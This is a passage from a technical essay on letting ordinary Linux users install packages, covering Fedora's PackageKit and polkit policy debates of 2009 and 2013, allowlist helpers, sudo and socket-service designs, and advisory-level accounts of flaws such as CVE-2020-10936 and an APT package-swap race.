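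Sysdream then had more success by listing the setuid programs in the packages. Sympa, a mailing list manager, contained two that passed their caller's environment variables on to scripts. An install helper avoids this mistake by clearing its environment. One of the programs let any user act as Sympa's own account, and the other let that account become root (CVE-2020-10936). The attack required only installing a signed package from the official repository and running the programs in it.

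Sysdream's test account belonged to wheel, but the attack needed that membership only for the installation. An ordinary user with an unrestricted install helper could have carried out the same attack. The two flaws date from 2020 and are weak evidence of how many packages have such flaws now. But a keyword search and a list of setuid files were enough to find a way to root, without a deep audit.

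### The Fedora thread of August 2022

The same two packages came up two years later on a Fedora mailing list. Roy reported a "serious system wide problem" with an add-on that offers to install a missing program when a user types its name. He wrote that any wheel user could install packages without root access or sudo, and asked whether he should propose removing the add-on.

Zaitsev (2022) answered, "Not a bug, but a feature," and Michael (2022) explained that it was by design. Members of wheel have unrestricted use of sudo, so they don't need to install and abuse sqliteODBC or Sympa. The password prompt would have asked for the wheel user's own password, so skipping it only helps somebody who sits down at an unlocked desktop. Michael thought most Fedora users were not too worried about that. In September 2023, an Arch Linux developer likewise closed a report by Aqa-Ib (2016) as not a bug,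 because a wheel user counts as an administrator.

However, Michael did find a bug, which was the outdated comment that Sysdream had set out to test. According to the comment, normal users did not need to authenticate to install signed packages. If that were true, he wrote, unprivileged users could install vulnerable packages and use them to gain privileges. The comment was correct when it was written on 21 August 2007, but PackageKit's developers made the policy stricter later that day.

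These replies therefore support Benson, because they defend passwordless installation for people who already have root by another route, and an install helper is meant for people who don't. Security advisories treat the permission the same way when users get it by accident. exploitDog's *GHSA-9pvg-w7xf-pgq7* (2022), a copy of an unreviewed GitHub advisory, describes a flaw in PackageKit before version 1.1.10 that let users without administrator privileges install signed packages. The flaw counts as a vulnerability because those users could install vulnerable packages, and its severity is 5.5 out of 10. Deutsche Telekom's *Pack2TheRoot (CVE-2026-41651)* (2026) describes a later PackageKit flaw that let any user install or remove system packages. It rates that flaw 8.8 because an attacker could use it to gain full root access.

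### Old versions, unsafe defaults, removals and full disks

The helper doesn't let a user ask for an old version with a known security hole, but apt-get can only install the newest version in the machine's catalogue. If the machine refreshes its catalogue daily, she may have some hours after a hole is announced to install the vulnerable version before the fix is listed. Refreshing the catalogue before each installation would close most of this gap but would slow the helper.

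An install service may also replace newer software with older versions. In *Command not found -> automatic install proposes downgrades?*, a thread on Fedora's forum, a user wanted one small package, rpkg, and PackageKit proposed downgrading a long list of others, including at least seven from systemd, which starts and supervises the machine's services. The user refused and tried again with the package manager DNF, which needed no downgrades. When apt-get runs without confirmation, it stops if it would have to downgrade a package, unless the caller adds an option to allow it.

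Some packages are safe only after someone has configured them. Debian's packages usually start their services on installation, so a user who installs a database or web server may open it to the network with its default settings before the administrator knows it exists. Readers of the LWN article pointed out that an administrator can prevent this on Debian with a one-line policy file, and that Red Hat and Fedora have long had a policy against starting services on installation.

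Installing one package can also remove another that conflicts with it, so a user who asks for a rival mail server might remove the one that everybody depends on. According to SoylentNews (2026), which reposted an article from 9to5Linux, APT 3.2's dependency solver can now remove packages that somebody installed by hand. This makes the helper's fixed option against removals more important. APT 3.2 also has commands to undo an installation or roll back to an earlier state, which would help an administrator repair an accident but can't take root away from someone who already has it.

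Finally, a user can fill the disk by installing packages. Disk quotas count files by owner, and installed files belong to root, so they do not count against the user who requested them. On a shared server, a full disk can stop logging, mail and other people's work. The helper could check free space before starting apt-get and refuse if too little would remain.

None of these four gives the user root directly, except installing an old version with a vulnerability that allows it. But she could not do any of them before, and the administrator has to decide whether to allow each one.

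### Counting what one request installs

The user types one name and the administrator sees one line in the log, but a single package can install several setuid programs. Sympa installs six, five that run as the account "sympa" and one that runs as root. Sysdream's attack used two of them. Only the owner and members of the group "sympa" could start the one that runs as root, so an administrator who checked only who could start setuid-root programs would have thought the package harmless.

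sqliteODBC is a single package, and its installation script looks modest too. The part that Sysdream printed refreshes the system's list of shared libraries, writes the same temporary file twice, and runs a configuration tool called odbcinst up to four times. All of this happens as root. odbcinst belongs to a different package, unixODBC, so somebody who reviews the script has to know how that tool behaves as well.

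An approved package can bring in others as dependencies, and their install scripts also run as root. In the bug report *PackageKit-command-not-found* (Albahrani, 2025), Fedora's installer listed the library yyjson along with fastfetch, a small program that prints a summary of the computer. On Debian, a new package can have three scripts: one that asks questions, one that runs before dpkg unpacks the files, and one that runs afterwards. A request that brings in ten new packages can run up to thirty scripts as root. dpkg may also rerun scripts from packages that were already installed, if those packages have registered an interest in a directory where new files appear.

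An administrator can make the count before adding a name to the allowlist:

1. Run apt-get's simulation mode for the name, on a machine with the same software as the server, and write down every package that it would install, upgrade or remove.
2. Download those packages without installing them, and use dpkg-deb, the tool that opens package files, to list their scripts. On Fedora, the rpm command can show the scripts of a package file.
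3. List the files in each package with their owners and permissions, and mark setuid programs, scheduled jobs, services, sudo rules and signing keys.
4. Read the scripts that remain, including what the programs they call will do.

The third step is quick and easy to automate, but the fourth takes time and knowledge, and an administrator who has to do it for three hundred packages will probably not do it properly. The result also holds only for the versions examined, since an upgrade can bring new scripts and dependencies.

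### A choice from a short allowlist

An administrator can test an allowlist by asking whether she would install every package on it herself today, with all dependencies, and leave them on the machine. If she would, the helper gives users little that she wasn't already willing to give them. Hardly any administrator would do this with an entire repository, because it would put tens of thousands of programs on a shared server, including every mail server, database and setuid tool the distribution offers.

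The test does not account for timing. The flaw in sqliteODBC could be exploited only while the installation script was running. If an administrator installs such a package, an attacker has to guess when. With a helper, the attacker can prepare the attack and then start the installation herself. She can also wait until a listed package has a known vulnerability and no fix. An administrator can reduce this second risk by removing a package from the list when an advisory appears, but someone has to monitor the advisories.

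gfortran is a good candidate for the list. A compiler needs no service, no account of its own and no setuid program, and whatever it produces runs with the permissions of the person who starts it. The user could have built the same compiler in her home directory. Fonts, documentation, editors and most programming libraries are similar. Mailing-list managers, database servers and anything that needs its own system account belong with the administrator, however useful they might be.

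So Benson's rule, that people should be allowed to install packages only if you would trust them with the root password, seems right for a whole repository but too strict for a list like this. A list of forty compilers and libraries doesn't give its users root unless one of the packages has a flaw in its scripts or somebody has tampered with it. The administrator can't rule out either, but she runs the same risk with every package she installs herself.

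### Could packages do with less power?

An allowlist restricts which packages a user can install, but each package still has all of root's power during installation. In October 2018 Lars Wirzenius asked on Debian's developer list whether this was necessary. He suggested that each package declare a profile, which dpkg would enforce on the package's scripts. A package with the "default" profile could install files only in /usr, one with the "kernel" profile could also change /boot, and one with the "core" profile could do anything.

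A malicious package could declare the "core" profile. One reader of the LWN article proposed having the administrator set the permitted profiles for each repository instead, so that APT would refuse a browser package that began declaring a broader one. The same reader doubted that this was worth the effort, because it would mainly catch mistakes.

Jover rejected the premise because dpkg is designed for packages that are fully trusted, share resources and fit into the rest of the system. To install an untrusted package safely, he said, dpkg would have to disable the package's dependencies, scripts, triggers, symbolic links and setuid bits, and keep it out of all the standard directories. The result would resemble a Debian package only in its file format. He added that the developers had audited only dpkg-deb and dpkg-source, the tools for opening package files, for use on untrusted data. Wise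 thought that a full solution would end up completely different, like Flatpak, which installs desktop applications in a sandbox.

Beaupré wanted to start anyway. He wrote that most outside repositories ship one program that needs no special privileges except to put files in /usr, and that there is no reason a browser like Chromium should be able to run anything as root. Others in the thread saw a benefit for honest packagers. Paride Legovini liked the idea of knowing that his font package could not break anybody's system, and Ralf Treinen thought that declaring a script's intended effects would help people who check packages for errors. But Tomas Pospisek feared that still more complexity would drive volunteers away.

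Jover and Beaupré were partly answering different questions. Jover is convincing about malicious packages, because limiting scripts does little if the same package can install a setuid program. But a helper that uses Debian's own repository is mostly exposed to accidental mistakes in packages, such as sqliteODBC's temporary file. Each script removed leaves one fewer place for such a mistake to run as root.

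Some of the measures that people have proposed exist today.

| Measure | What it restricts | State |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-By | Which key may sign for which repository | In APT since version 1.1 |
| Pinning | Which repository may supply or upgrade a package | In APT, but repositories on the same host are hard to tell apart |
| Newest version only | The user's choice of version | Easy to enforce in the helper |
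| No automatic start of services | What runs after installation | A setting on Debian, the normal policy on Fedora |
| Refusal of setuid files | Which permissions a package's files may have | An idea for dpkg; a helper could check for itself |
| Declarative packaging | What a package can do besides copying files | In progress on Debian, partly in use on Fedora |

Signed-By and pinning matter most when the machine uses an outside repository alongside the official one. If Signed-By isn't set for a repository, APT accepts signatures from any key in its general key directory, so a vendor's key could be used to sign packages that appear to come from Debian. Debian Wiki's *Instructions for using a third-party repository* recommends tying each key to its repository and giving the repository a low pin priority. At priority 100, for example, APT can upgrade packages that came from the outside repository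 but won't use it to replace software that came from Debian.

These settings restrict only which packages APT will accept. An accepted package's scripts still run as root, and according to the same instructions they can override the priorities or authorise new keys. A vendor can therefore escape the limits by getting one package installed. The instructions also include a warning that nobody has audited the suggested pinning against a hostile repository owner.

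A helper could examine each download before installing it, as in the count above, and refuse packages that contain setuid files or services. This check would miss a setuid bit that a maintainer script sets after dpkg unpacks the file. A strict helper would therefore also refuse packages with any script that the administrator hasn't approved. This would exclude a lot of harmless software, since ordinary packages still use scripts for routine jobs.

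Declarative packaging would remove much of that difficulty. A package would state that it needs, say, an account or a service, and the package manager's own code would create it. Beaupré's Debian Wiki page collects several such proposals, and the dpkg developers are working on a specification. In a comment on the LWN article, a Fedora packager described a related change, in which the package that owns a directory provides one script to handle whatever other packages put there. A package that installs a library, for example, no longer needs its own script to update the list of libraries. This has reduced the number of scripts on Fedora, but in 2018 there were "still a lot". The packager hoped scripts would one day be rare enough for the installer to flag any package that has one.

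### A checked package that could still change: CVE-2026-109518

All of this assumes that APT installs the same package it checked. On 4 November 2026, Debian, Ubuntu and APT's developers disclosed a flaw, found by the researcher Max Justicz, that let an attacker on the network replace a package after APT had verified it. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-109518 APT vulnerability fixes available* rates the flaw's severity as high (7.7 out of 10). APT's developers call it critical, according to The Hacker News' *Debian and Ubuntu APT Flaw Lets MitM Attackers Swap Verified Packages* (2026).

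The flaw was in the part of APT that downloads files over HTTP, the unencrypted web protocol. Debian's advisory, as ilSoftware.it's *Ubuntu e Debian, falla in APT permette attacchi root* (2026) reports it, traces it to the way APT handled redirects, which are replies that send a downloader to another address. Cybernews' *Careful with “apt upgrade”* gives the order of events:

1. APT requests two packages, and the attacker redirects both requests to the same address. APT treats them as one download and links both names to the same data on the disk.
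2. The attacker interrupts the transfer with ordinary server errors, so APT tries again and continues where it left off.
3. APT finishes one package and finds that its checksum is correct. The continued download of the other package then overwrites the same data.
4. APT installs the altered package, and its scripts run as root.

This is a check-to-use race like the one in sqliteODBC's script, but inside the package manager. The signatures and checksums were valid, but APT didn't make sure the data stayed the same after checking it.

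The attacker must be able to change the traffic between the machine and the package server, for example by running a mirror or a proxy, and the machine must be installing something. APT must also be set to retry failed downloads. It has retried three times by default since version 2.3.2, so Debian 12, Ubuntu 22.04 and later releases were exposed. Older releases were exposed only where an administrator or a script had turned retries on. APT's developers think many scripts may have.

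| Release | Exposed by default | Fixed version of APT |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 11 | No | 2.2.5 |
| Debian 12 | Yes | Security update available |
| Debian 13 | Yes | 3.0.4 |
| Ubuntu 20.04 | No | 2.0.12+esm1 |
| Ubuntu 22.04 | Yes | 2.4.15ubuntu0.1 |
| Ubuntu 24.04 | Yes | 2.8.4ubuntu0.1 |
| Ubuntu 26.04 | Yes | 3.2.1ubuntu0.1 |
| Ubuntu 26.10 | Yes | 3.3.3ubuntu0.1 |

The Ubuntu versions come from Ubuntu, and the Debian 11 version comes from The Hacker News. Root.cz's *Chyba v APT umožňuje vyměnit v Debianu a Ubuntu ověřený balíček* reports fixes for both Debian 12 and 13. Debian's *PASSED piuparts logs in trixie-security* (2026) lists version 3.0.4 among the Debian 13 security packages, and this is presumably the fix. Debian's testing branch still had a vulnerable version on the afternoon of the disclosure.

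Because the fix arrives through APT, Ubuntu advises administrators to set the number of retries to zero while they install it. Package sources that use HTTPS also protect against an attacker on the network path.

An allowlist does not help against this attack. When the user asks for gfortran, which is on the list, APT installs whatever the attacker has put in its place. A helper can make the attack easier, because an attacker who controls part of the network can start an installation from an ordinary account instead of waiting for the administrator to install something. Most requests bring in dependencies, so they usually include the two downloads that the attack requires. Until the administrator has updated APT, the helper's fixed options should set the retries to zero, although downloads will then occasionally fail.

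## What happened when Fedora let ordinary users install signed packages?

Fedora 12, released on 17 November 2009, let users who weren't administrators install any package from its signed repositories without a password. Frields (2009), in *Fedora 12 to remove unprivileged package installation*, listed three conditions: the user had to be logged in at the local console (the machine's own screen and keyboard), the packages had to be signed with a key the machine already trusted, and they had to come from an approved repository. The permission was one of PackageKit's default polkit settings. Frields, the project's leader, announced its reversal two days after the release.

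### Why the default changed

The idea was more than a year old. In April 2008, Zeuthen, who maintained PolicyKit (as polkit was then called), asked for PackageKit to allow signed packages by default and to require the administrator's password for all others (*Authorization to require must depend on whether package is signed*, 2008). According to Williamson (2009), who worked on Fedora's quality assurance, PackageKit's developers made the change in PackageKit itself, not just in Fedora's version.

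Fedora 11 had asked for the root password the first time a user installed something, with a checkbox to remember the authorisation permanently. polkit's developers removed the checkbox. Clasen (2009), in *PackageKit policy*, called remembered authorisations a "somewhat questionable feature" that also made the dialogs awkward. The developers planned to replace remembered authorisations with roles, each with its own permissions. An administrator would assign a role to each account with a graphical tool, but the tool wasn't ready in time for Fedora 12.

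In a message that a reader quoted under *Fedora 12 to remove unprivileged package installation*, Owen Taylor explained that without roles, PackageKit needed one fixed policy for all users. For each action, it had to allow, refuse or ask for the root password, though an administrator could still write rules for particular users by hand. Hughes, PackageKit's author, chose to allow signed packages. Taylor thought this was clearly right for the common case, a machine whose only user is also its administrator.

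The developers also thought people had to type passwords too often. According to a Slashdot reader's summary of their argument, people who see a password prompt for every installation get used to typing the password without thinking, and would pay more attention if prompts were rare. Hughes (2009) similarly claimed in *Local users get to play root?* that typing the root password makes a system no more secure and possibly less secure. Matthew Garrett gave one reason in *Comments on "Fedora 12 and unprivileged package installation"*, which is that an attacker who controls a user's session can alter the terminal program to record the password as the user types it.

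### The reaction

The day after the release, nodata (2009) started the thread *Yikes! When was it decided that non-root users get to play root?* on Fedora's development mailing list. Clasen came back from a week's holiday to find more than a thousand messages about the policy.

Many of the objections were practical. Simo Sorce wrote in nodata's thread that he gave friends accounts on his home machine and didn't want them to install anything without asking him. Tim Waugh pointed out that a user could fill the disk by installing everything. nodata repeated Benson's argument about packages with known security holes. A reader of *Fedora 12 updates PackageKit* (2009) wrote that if an administrator had deliberately removed cron, the program that runs scheduled jobs, an ordinary user could now reinstall it.

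Casey Dahlin argued that developers should choose security defaults for the strictest case, not the most common one. Somebody may exploit a lax default before an administrator changes it. As Jeff Garzik noted under *Fedora 12 lets unprivileged users install packages* (2009), an administrator who had already secured a shared Fedora 11 workstation would lose that protection by upgrading, and the release notes didn't mention the change. Hughes apologised for the omission. Testers had missed the change because packages in Fedora's development branch were unsigned, so PackageKit still required a password to install them.

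Readers of the same article also argued about installation scripts. One, dskoll, wrote that packagers assume whoever installs a package already has root, so they don't write their scripts to withstand a hostile local user. Another, mebrown, had counted the lines of script in the packages on his own Fedora 11 machine and found a mean of two lines per package and a median of zero. dskoll replied that the new policy exposed the machine to every signed package in Fedora, not only the few hundred its owner wanted. Sysdream's later findings support dskoll, since a typical desktop needs neither sqliteODBC nor Sympa.

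None of these critics reported an attack. Hughes changed the setting back on 19 November, and Fedora released the update on 24 November, so the default lasted about a week on machines that installed updates promptly. That was too short to show whether users would have abused it.

### Morris's argument and the replies

Morris (2009), in *PackageKit policy*, made the most detailed case against the default a few hours after the reversal. He disagreed with Taylor even about single-user machines. Many people who own their computer use root only for maintenance and browse the web from an ordinary account. If a malicious page takes over the browser, the attacker can act as that user but needs a second flaw to gain root. Morris thought Fedora 12 made the second step easier in several ways:

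- **A new route to root's privileges.** Any program in the user's session could now start an installation, and all the code that runs as root during the installation became a target.
- **More software to attack.** The attacker could add any current package that the machine didn't have. Morris believed, though he wasn't certain, that this included old versions with known security holes.
- **Danger to other users.** Root or the web server's account might end up running a flawed program that somebody else had installed.
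- **Changes to mandatory access policy.** Fedora uses SELinux, a set of rules that the kernel enforces in addition to file permissions and that can restrict even programs running as root. Those rules come in a package, so a user without administrator rights could update them.

Morris considered the last of these a fundamental break in the security model. In a later message that Walters (2009) quoted, he added that it didn't matter whether the new rules were weaker, because nobody should be able to change them without the specific privilege to do so.

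Garrett (2009) replied in the same thread that he knew almost nobody with a single-user machine who logged in separately as root to install packages. People enter the root password in their normal session, so an attacker who controls that session gains root the next time they type it. He also expected that most Fedora 10 and 11 users had ticked the box to remember their authorisation, which left them as exposed as Fedora 12 did. Garrett limited both points to single-user machines and agreed that the default was wrong for many other cases.

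Both replies fail on a shared server. A user who needs a compiler there never enters the root password, so an attacker who takes over her account gains nothing by waiting for her to enter it. She also couldn't have ticked the box in Fedora 11 unless an administrator typed the password for her.

Hughes made a different argument in nodata's thread. He said that a person sitting at a machine can restart it and get a root shell from the boot menu, which is much quicker than looking for a flawed package. This also applies to a family computer with several users, but not to a laboratory machine with a password on its boot menu. nodata described servers in locked racks that people reach through shared terminals, where a restart would set off the monitoring system. The argument also doesn't apply to malicious software, which can request a package from the user's session but can't choose an entry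 from the boot menu. Garzik made a similar point on LWN, writing that keeping remote users out works only until the next browser bug.

In a message of 18 November, Hughes also called Fedora 11's remembered authorisations arguably the greater weakness. This is plausible for machines where somebody had ticked the box, but on others Fedora 11 still asked for the password. He also objected to keeping a default just because it was decades old, since by that argument Fedora could go on using graphical tools that ran two million lines of code as root in the user's session. His objection holds on any machine, shared or not, but it supports replacing those tools with an install service, which can still ask for a password.

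Continuing the discussion with Morris over the weekend, Garrett argued that even an administrator should need extra authentication for some actions, and gave the example of a bug in Firefox that writes directly to the disk. Morris answered that permission to install every signed package might include the ability to do that, and that "nobody really knows and you have no way to find out". Morris was right about a repository with thousands of packages, but an administrator can largely find out what the packages on a short allowlist make possible.

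### A written policy

Fedora had no written rule against what Hughes did. Adams (2009), in *Security policy oversight needed?*, complained that any package maintainer could change the system's security policy without announcing it or getting approval. Fedora's quality assurance group then wrote a policy, because its members couldn't test for violations without one. Williamson, in *Draft privilege escalation policy for comments*, admitted that the subject was outside the group's expertise. Members of Red Hat's security team helped with the draft.

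Fedora's *Privilege escalation policy* requires administrative authentication before an unprivileged user can change how the system behaves for others. This means entering the root password or, where the administrator has set it up, the password of an account with administrator rights. The listed actions include adding, removing or downgrading software for the whole machine, stopping system services, and changing the clock.

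This policy would apply to an install helper if Fedora distributed it. The policy covers setuid programs as well as polkit settings. It also covers code that lets a user cause an installation indirectly, so a helper that runs a package manager to do the work would still be covered. Any new mechanism for gaining privileges needs approval from the Fedora Engineering Steering Committee (FESCo), which decides technical questions for the distribution. An administrator can still set up a helper on her own server, because the policy is for packages that Fedora ships.

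### Helpers for fonts, codecs and dictionaries

In 2013, PackageKit 0.8.8 restored the permissive default. A Fedora contributor called misc took the matter straight to FESCo in *guidance from FESCO on packagekit upstream policykit change*, hoping to avoid another flame war. The new version was already in Fedora 19 and 20, which were still in development, and was about to reach Fedora 18 as an update. Hughes agreed to undo the change for Fedora 18, but wanted to discuss it for Fedora 19 and to keep it in PackageKit itself.

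This time, much of the argument was about applications that install their own add-ons. For example, the music player Rhythmbox offers to install a codec, a component that decodes an audio or video format, when it can't play a file. Other programs do the same for fonts and dictionaries. Users disliked typing a password each time, but PackageKit's permission to install covered every package, so a user who could add a font without a password could also add a web server.

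misc proposed separate helpers to fix this:

1. Fedora creates a group called "installer-software", which contains accounts for programs and no people.
2. polkit lets members of the group install packages from trusted repositories without a password.
3. One or more background services run under accounts in this group. Each accepts requests for one kind of package, such as fonts, and checks that the requested package is of that kind.
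4. Rhythmbox and similar applications send their requests to these services instead of to PackageKit.

People could then install fonts and codecs without a password but would still need one for everything else. This design is close to the install helper for the shared server, except that it uses background services instead of a setuid program and approves packages by kind instead of by name.

One commenter on the ticket asked what the helpers would achieve that a new function in PackageKit wouldn't. Each helper would still need a rule about which packages to allow, and the new group didn't settle what the default should be. Hughes and misc had already considered extending PackageKit, but they thought PackageKit would then need a change for every new application. PackageKit's developers found the helpers too complex to administer and suggested a list of allowed package-name prefixes instead,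 such as "gstreamer-" for codecs. Such a list is easy to maintain, but it also allows future packages that nobody has examined.

sgallagh, another participant, described an attack that would work against a helper limited to codecs. Suppose researchers find a flaw in a video codec that lets an attacker gain privileges. A user who knows about it opens a specially made video, the player installs the flawed codec, and the video exploits it. This is Benson's objection again, with a package that most people would consider harmless. misc had called fonts and dictionaries "just content", but codecs are programs, so they carry more risk. Adam Williamson pointed out that a helper could also have bugs. A printer tool that should install only printer packages might have a flaw that lets a user install anything.

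A similar idea had come up in 2009, when Walters suggested letting users install applications but not other packages. PackageKit could recognise an application by the file that adds it to the desktop menu. Antill (2009) replied that this was still far too broad. A menu entry shows that a program has a graphical interface, but the package may also contain a setuid file or start a service.

### The decision of 22 May 2013

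Later in the ticket's discussion, Hughes listed things that anybody could do at an unlocked desktop without installing a package, such as running a downloaded keylogger, deleting the user's files, or uploading the browser's data. A participant called mitr answered that this argument only worked for single-user computers. Fedora also ran on family computers, on machines with throwaway accounts for visitors, and in university laboratories. mitr conceded that the default was probably harmless on a server with a single owner, because PackageKit required an active local session, which an attacker who took over the web server's account wouldn't have.

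notting compared the password requirement to parental controls that Fedora switched on for everyone. But he also noted that the new default directly violated Fedora's policy, and suggested dropping the prompt for administrators and keeping it for other users. sgallagh supported an exception for the wheel group, provided that applications still asked for a yes or no before installing anything.

FESCo adopted this compromise on 22 May 2013. An administrator logged in locally and in the active session can install, update and remove signed software without a password, though applications should ask for confirmation first. Everyone else needs an administrator's password. The written policy now includes the exception for installing Fedora-signed packages.

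The decision removed the password prompt for people who own their machines, so there was less reason to build misc's helpers. But a student on a laboratory computer still couldn't add a font by herself. In both 2009 and 2013, Fedora rejected the idea of ordinary users installing any package they chose from the repository. It never tried letting them install from a short list of packages, so neither episode shows how well that would work.

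FESCo's decision almost failed to take effect. notting had written the polkit rule, but nobody had added it to the package. Williamson (2013), in *Implement package installation policy agreed in FESCo #1115*, reported this on 17 June, shortly before the freeze for Fedora 19's final release. In his test, a user without administrator rights could still install any package from the repositories, but with the corrected version the same user needed the root password. Fedora published the correction on 23 June.

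### The present rules

Fedora still uses the 2013 compromise, which Roy reported as a problem in 2022. The newer install service, dnf5daemon, has the same rule. It comes in a separate package, *dnf5daemon-server-polkit*, which is available for Fedora 43 and later and lets wheel members in an active local session install packages from trusted repositories. An administrator can presumably leave that package out and keep the service.

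Fedora's atomic desktops, such as Silverblue, have more detailed rules. On these systems, rpm-ostree updates the operating system as a complete image instead of package by package. *Unprivileged updates for Fedora Atomic Desktops* (Henning and Ravier, 2024) proposed new polkit rules for Fedora 41 that give ordinary users one more permission and require administrators to enter a password more often. The rules apply to people with an active local session.

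| Operation | Ordinary user | Wheel member |
|---|---|---|
| Update the system or refresh the package catalogue | No password | No password |
| Install or remove packages from the repositories | Password needed | No password |
| Return to the previous system image | Password needed | No password |
| Install a package file from disk | Password needed | Password needed |
| Switch to another image or change the kernel's start-up options | Password needed | Password needed |

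Henning and Ravier wrote that the old rules weren't directly a security problem, since members of the wheel group are already administrators. They wanted to reduce mistakes by having administrators confirm the more dangerous operations.

They considered updates entirely safe for ordinary users to start, and Silverblue already installed them automatically by default. The user doesn't choose the packages or their versions, so she can't do what Benson feared and install a flawed program of her choice. But if an update breaks something, she needs an administrator to return the machine to its previous image. Moving to a new major version of Fedora also requires an administrator, because rpm-ostree treats it as switching to another image.

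## Should the privileged part be a setuid program, a sudo rule or a background service?

Fedora's install permission works through PackageKit and polkit, but the administrator of the forty-account server could also use the setuid helper, a sudo rule for a script, or a small install service. These designs differ in how the user's request reaches a process with root privileges.

### A sudo rule for a fixed script

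sudo is itself a setuid program. When a user types `sudo` and a command, it looks for a rule that matches the user, the machine and the command. If it finds one, it starts the command as root. The administrator therefore doesn't have to write a privileged program in C. The helper's checks can go into a script, because the script's interpreter already has root's real and effective IDs when it starts.

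The rule takes one line. doas, a smaller alternative to sudo that comes from OpenBSD and also runs on Linux, needs one line too:

```
# sudo
%pkginstall ALL=(root) NOPASSWD: /usr/local/sbin/install-approved

# doas
permit nopass :pkginstall as root cmd /usr/local/sbin/install-approved
```

Both rules let members of the group pkginstall run the script as root without a password. Neither restricts the arguments, so the script has to check the package name as the helper did. The administrator could instead write one rule per package that requires the package's name as the argument, so that sudo or doas refuses any other name. This is practical for a list of forty packages. Using a wildcard in place of the name would be a mistake, because wildcards in a sudo rule's arguments also match spaces, which would let the user add options after the name.

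By default, sudo discards most of the caller's environment variables and closes stray open files. It also writes the caller's name and the full command to the system log, and logs refused attempts. The script it runs still starts in the caller's working directory, with her resource limits and terminal, so the script should reset these itself. An administrator who writes a setuid helper has to program all of this.

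### PackageKit and polkit

PackageKit avoids the setuid bit for installations. In a 2008 FAQ, PackageKit's developers described packagekitd, a daemon that serves the whole machine and takes requests over D-Bus, the message system that Linux programs use to call each other. A request goes through these steps:

1. The user's program, such as a graphical software manager, creates a transaction, which is PackageKit's record of one request. If packagekitd isn't running, this first message starts it as root.
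2. The program calls a method on the transaction, for example to install certain packages.
3. PackageKit asks polkit whether this user may perform this kind of action. polkit consults its rules and answers yes or no, or has a separate program in the user's session ask for a password.
4. If the answer is yes, PackageKit puts the transaction in a queue. A backend, the component for one particular package manager, then carries it out.

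The administrator can override PackageKit's default authorization settings with rule files under /etc/polkit-1/rules.d. The defaults can let polkit remember a password for a few minutes, but Debian stopped allowing this for downgrades and removals in April 2018, according to the package's changelog (Debian, 2026).

The user on the shared server logs in over the network, so a default for people at the console doesn't cover her. The administrator could write a polkit rule for her group, but PackageKit's usual permission covers every signed package, and a short allowlist would need extra code.

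PackageKit keeps a history of transactions. According to its changelog, *NEWS*, two backends have also recorded the requesting user's ID in the package manager's own database since version 1.0.8.

### A small service on a local socket

An administrator who wants the short list without a setuid program can write an install service. It uses a Unix socket, a connection point that appears as a file and that other machines can't reach. The file's permissions limit who may connect, so the administrator can restrict access to pkginstall.

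1. systemd creates the socket when the machine starts, and waits.
2. The user runs a small client program without any privileges. It connects to the socket and sends one line with the package name.
3. systemd starts a new copy of the service, as root, for this connection.
4. The service asks the kernel which user is at the other end. The kernel recorded her user ID when the client connected, so the client can't claim to be somebody else.
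5. The service reads the line, up to a fixed length and within a time limit. It then makes the same checks as the setuid helper, runs apt-get and sends back a status code.

A background service can skip most of the steps a setuid helper takes to reset inherited state, because systemd sets its environment, working directory, resource limits and open files. The caller controls only the connection and what she sends through it. She can still send a very long line, or connect a thousand times and send nothing, so the service needs a length limit, a time limit and a maximum number of connections.

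The kernel also reports the client's process ID, but the service shouldn't use it to identify the user, because the process may have changed or ended by the time the service looks it up. polkit had a check-to-use race of this kind in 2013 (CVE-2013-4288). Some services gave polkit only a process ID, and polkit looked up the process's owner later. By then, the process could be running a setuid program and appear to belong to root.

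A service can also be interrupted by its own upgrade. In January 2023, Debian changed its PackageKit package so that upgrading it no longer stops the daemon, because PackageKit might be running the upgrade. Stopping it halfway would break the package manager until somebody repaired it by hand. The administrator of a home-made service also needs to avoid restarting it during an installation.

### run0 and the comparison

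systemd's run0, introduced in version 256 in June 2024, does sudo's job without a setuid program. It asks systemd to start the command as another user, and systemd uses polkit to authorise the request. The command then runs as a new service with its own terminal.

Permission to use run0 normally lets a user run any command as root, so run0 can replace an administrator's sudo but doesn't provide a narrow grant. To allow only a single operation, the administrator could define a systemd service that runs the install job and write a polkit rule that lets the group start only that service. She should then test that the rule doesn't also let a user start a temporary service they have defined under the same name.

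| Design | Who starts the privileged process | What it inherits from the caller | Where the policy is | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setuid helper | The caller | Nearly everything, including environment, open files, limits and terminal | The program file's group, the helper's code and its allowlist | Whatever the helper writes |
| sudo or doas rule | The caller starts sudo or doas, which starts the script | Working directory, limits, terminal and a few environment variables | The sudo or doas configuration, and the script | The user and the command |
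| PackageKit | The system, when the first request arrives | The contents of messages | polkit's defaults and rules | Past transactions, and with some backends the user's number |
| Socket service | systemd, for each connection | The data that the caller sends | The socket's permissions, the service's code and its allowlist | Whatever the service writes, and systemd's record of each start |
| run0 | systemd | The working directory and some terminal settings | polkit's defaults and rules | systemd's record of each start |

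### Why no_new_privs stops sudo but not a service

A process can set no_new_privs, which is irreversible and passes to child processes, on itself without being root. The kernel's documentation describes the setting as a promise about `execve`, the call with which a process starts a new program. Once the setting is on, that call can't give the process any privilege it didn't already have. This disables the setgid bit and file capabilities as well as the setuid bit. (Linux capabilities are separate pieces of root's power that the administrator can attach to a program file, and have little in common with the tokens that Hardy proposed.)

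If user 1004 runs the setuid helper under no_new_privs, the kernel starts it with effective ID 1004. The helper can't become root, so apt-get can't write to the system directories. sudo fails for the same reason and prints a message about the setting.

A request to an install service still works under no_new_privs. The client keeps ID 1004 and connects to a socket without starting a privileged program. The installation happens in a process that systemd started, which never had no_new_privs set. The documentation warns that no_new_privs doesn't prevent privilege changes that don't involve `execve`.

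The documentation also gives a reason to use the setting widely. If everything a user runs has it, she can't attack setuid programs directly and must first take over a process without it. systemd can apply the setting to the whole machine, and run0's manual gives such systems as a reason to use run0. On such a machine, a flaw in sudo or in the linker's treatment of setuid programs no longer gives an ordinary account a direct route to root.

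However, every setuid program that people still need has to be replaced by a service. Users change their passwords with `passwd`, and some of them mount disks or use sudo. Polkit has also traditionally checked passwords with a small setuid program, although recent versions can run it as a service. Each replacement is another root process that accepts requests from users, and no_new_privs doesn't protect it.

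### Pack2TheRoot

Deutsche Telekom's Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, disclosed the PackageKit flaw Pack2TheRoot (CVE-2026-41651) in April 2026. Deutsche Telekom traces the flaw to how PackageKit handled requests it classed as harmless.

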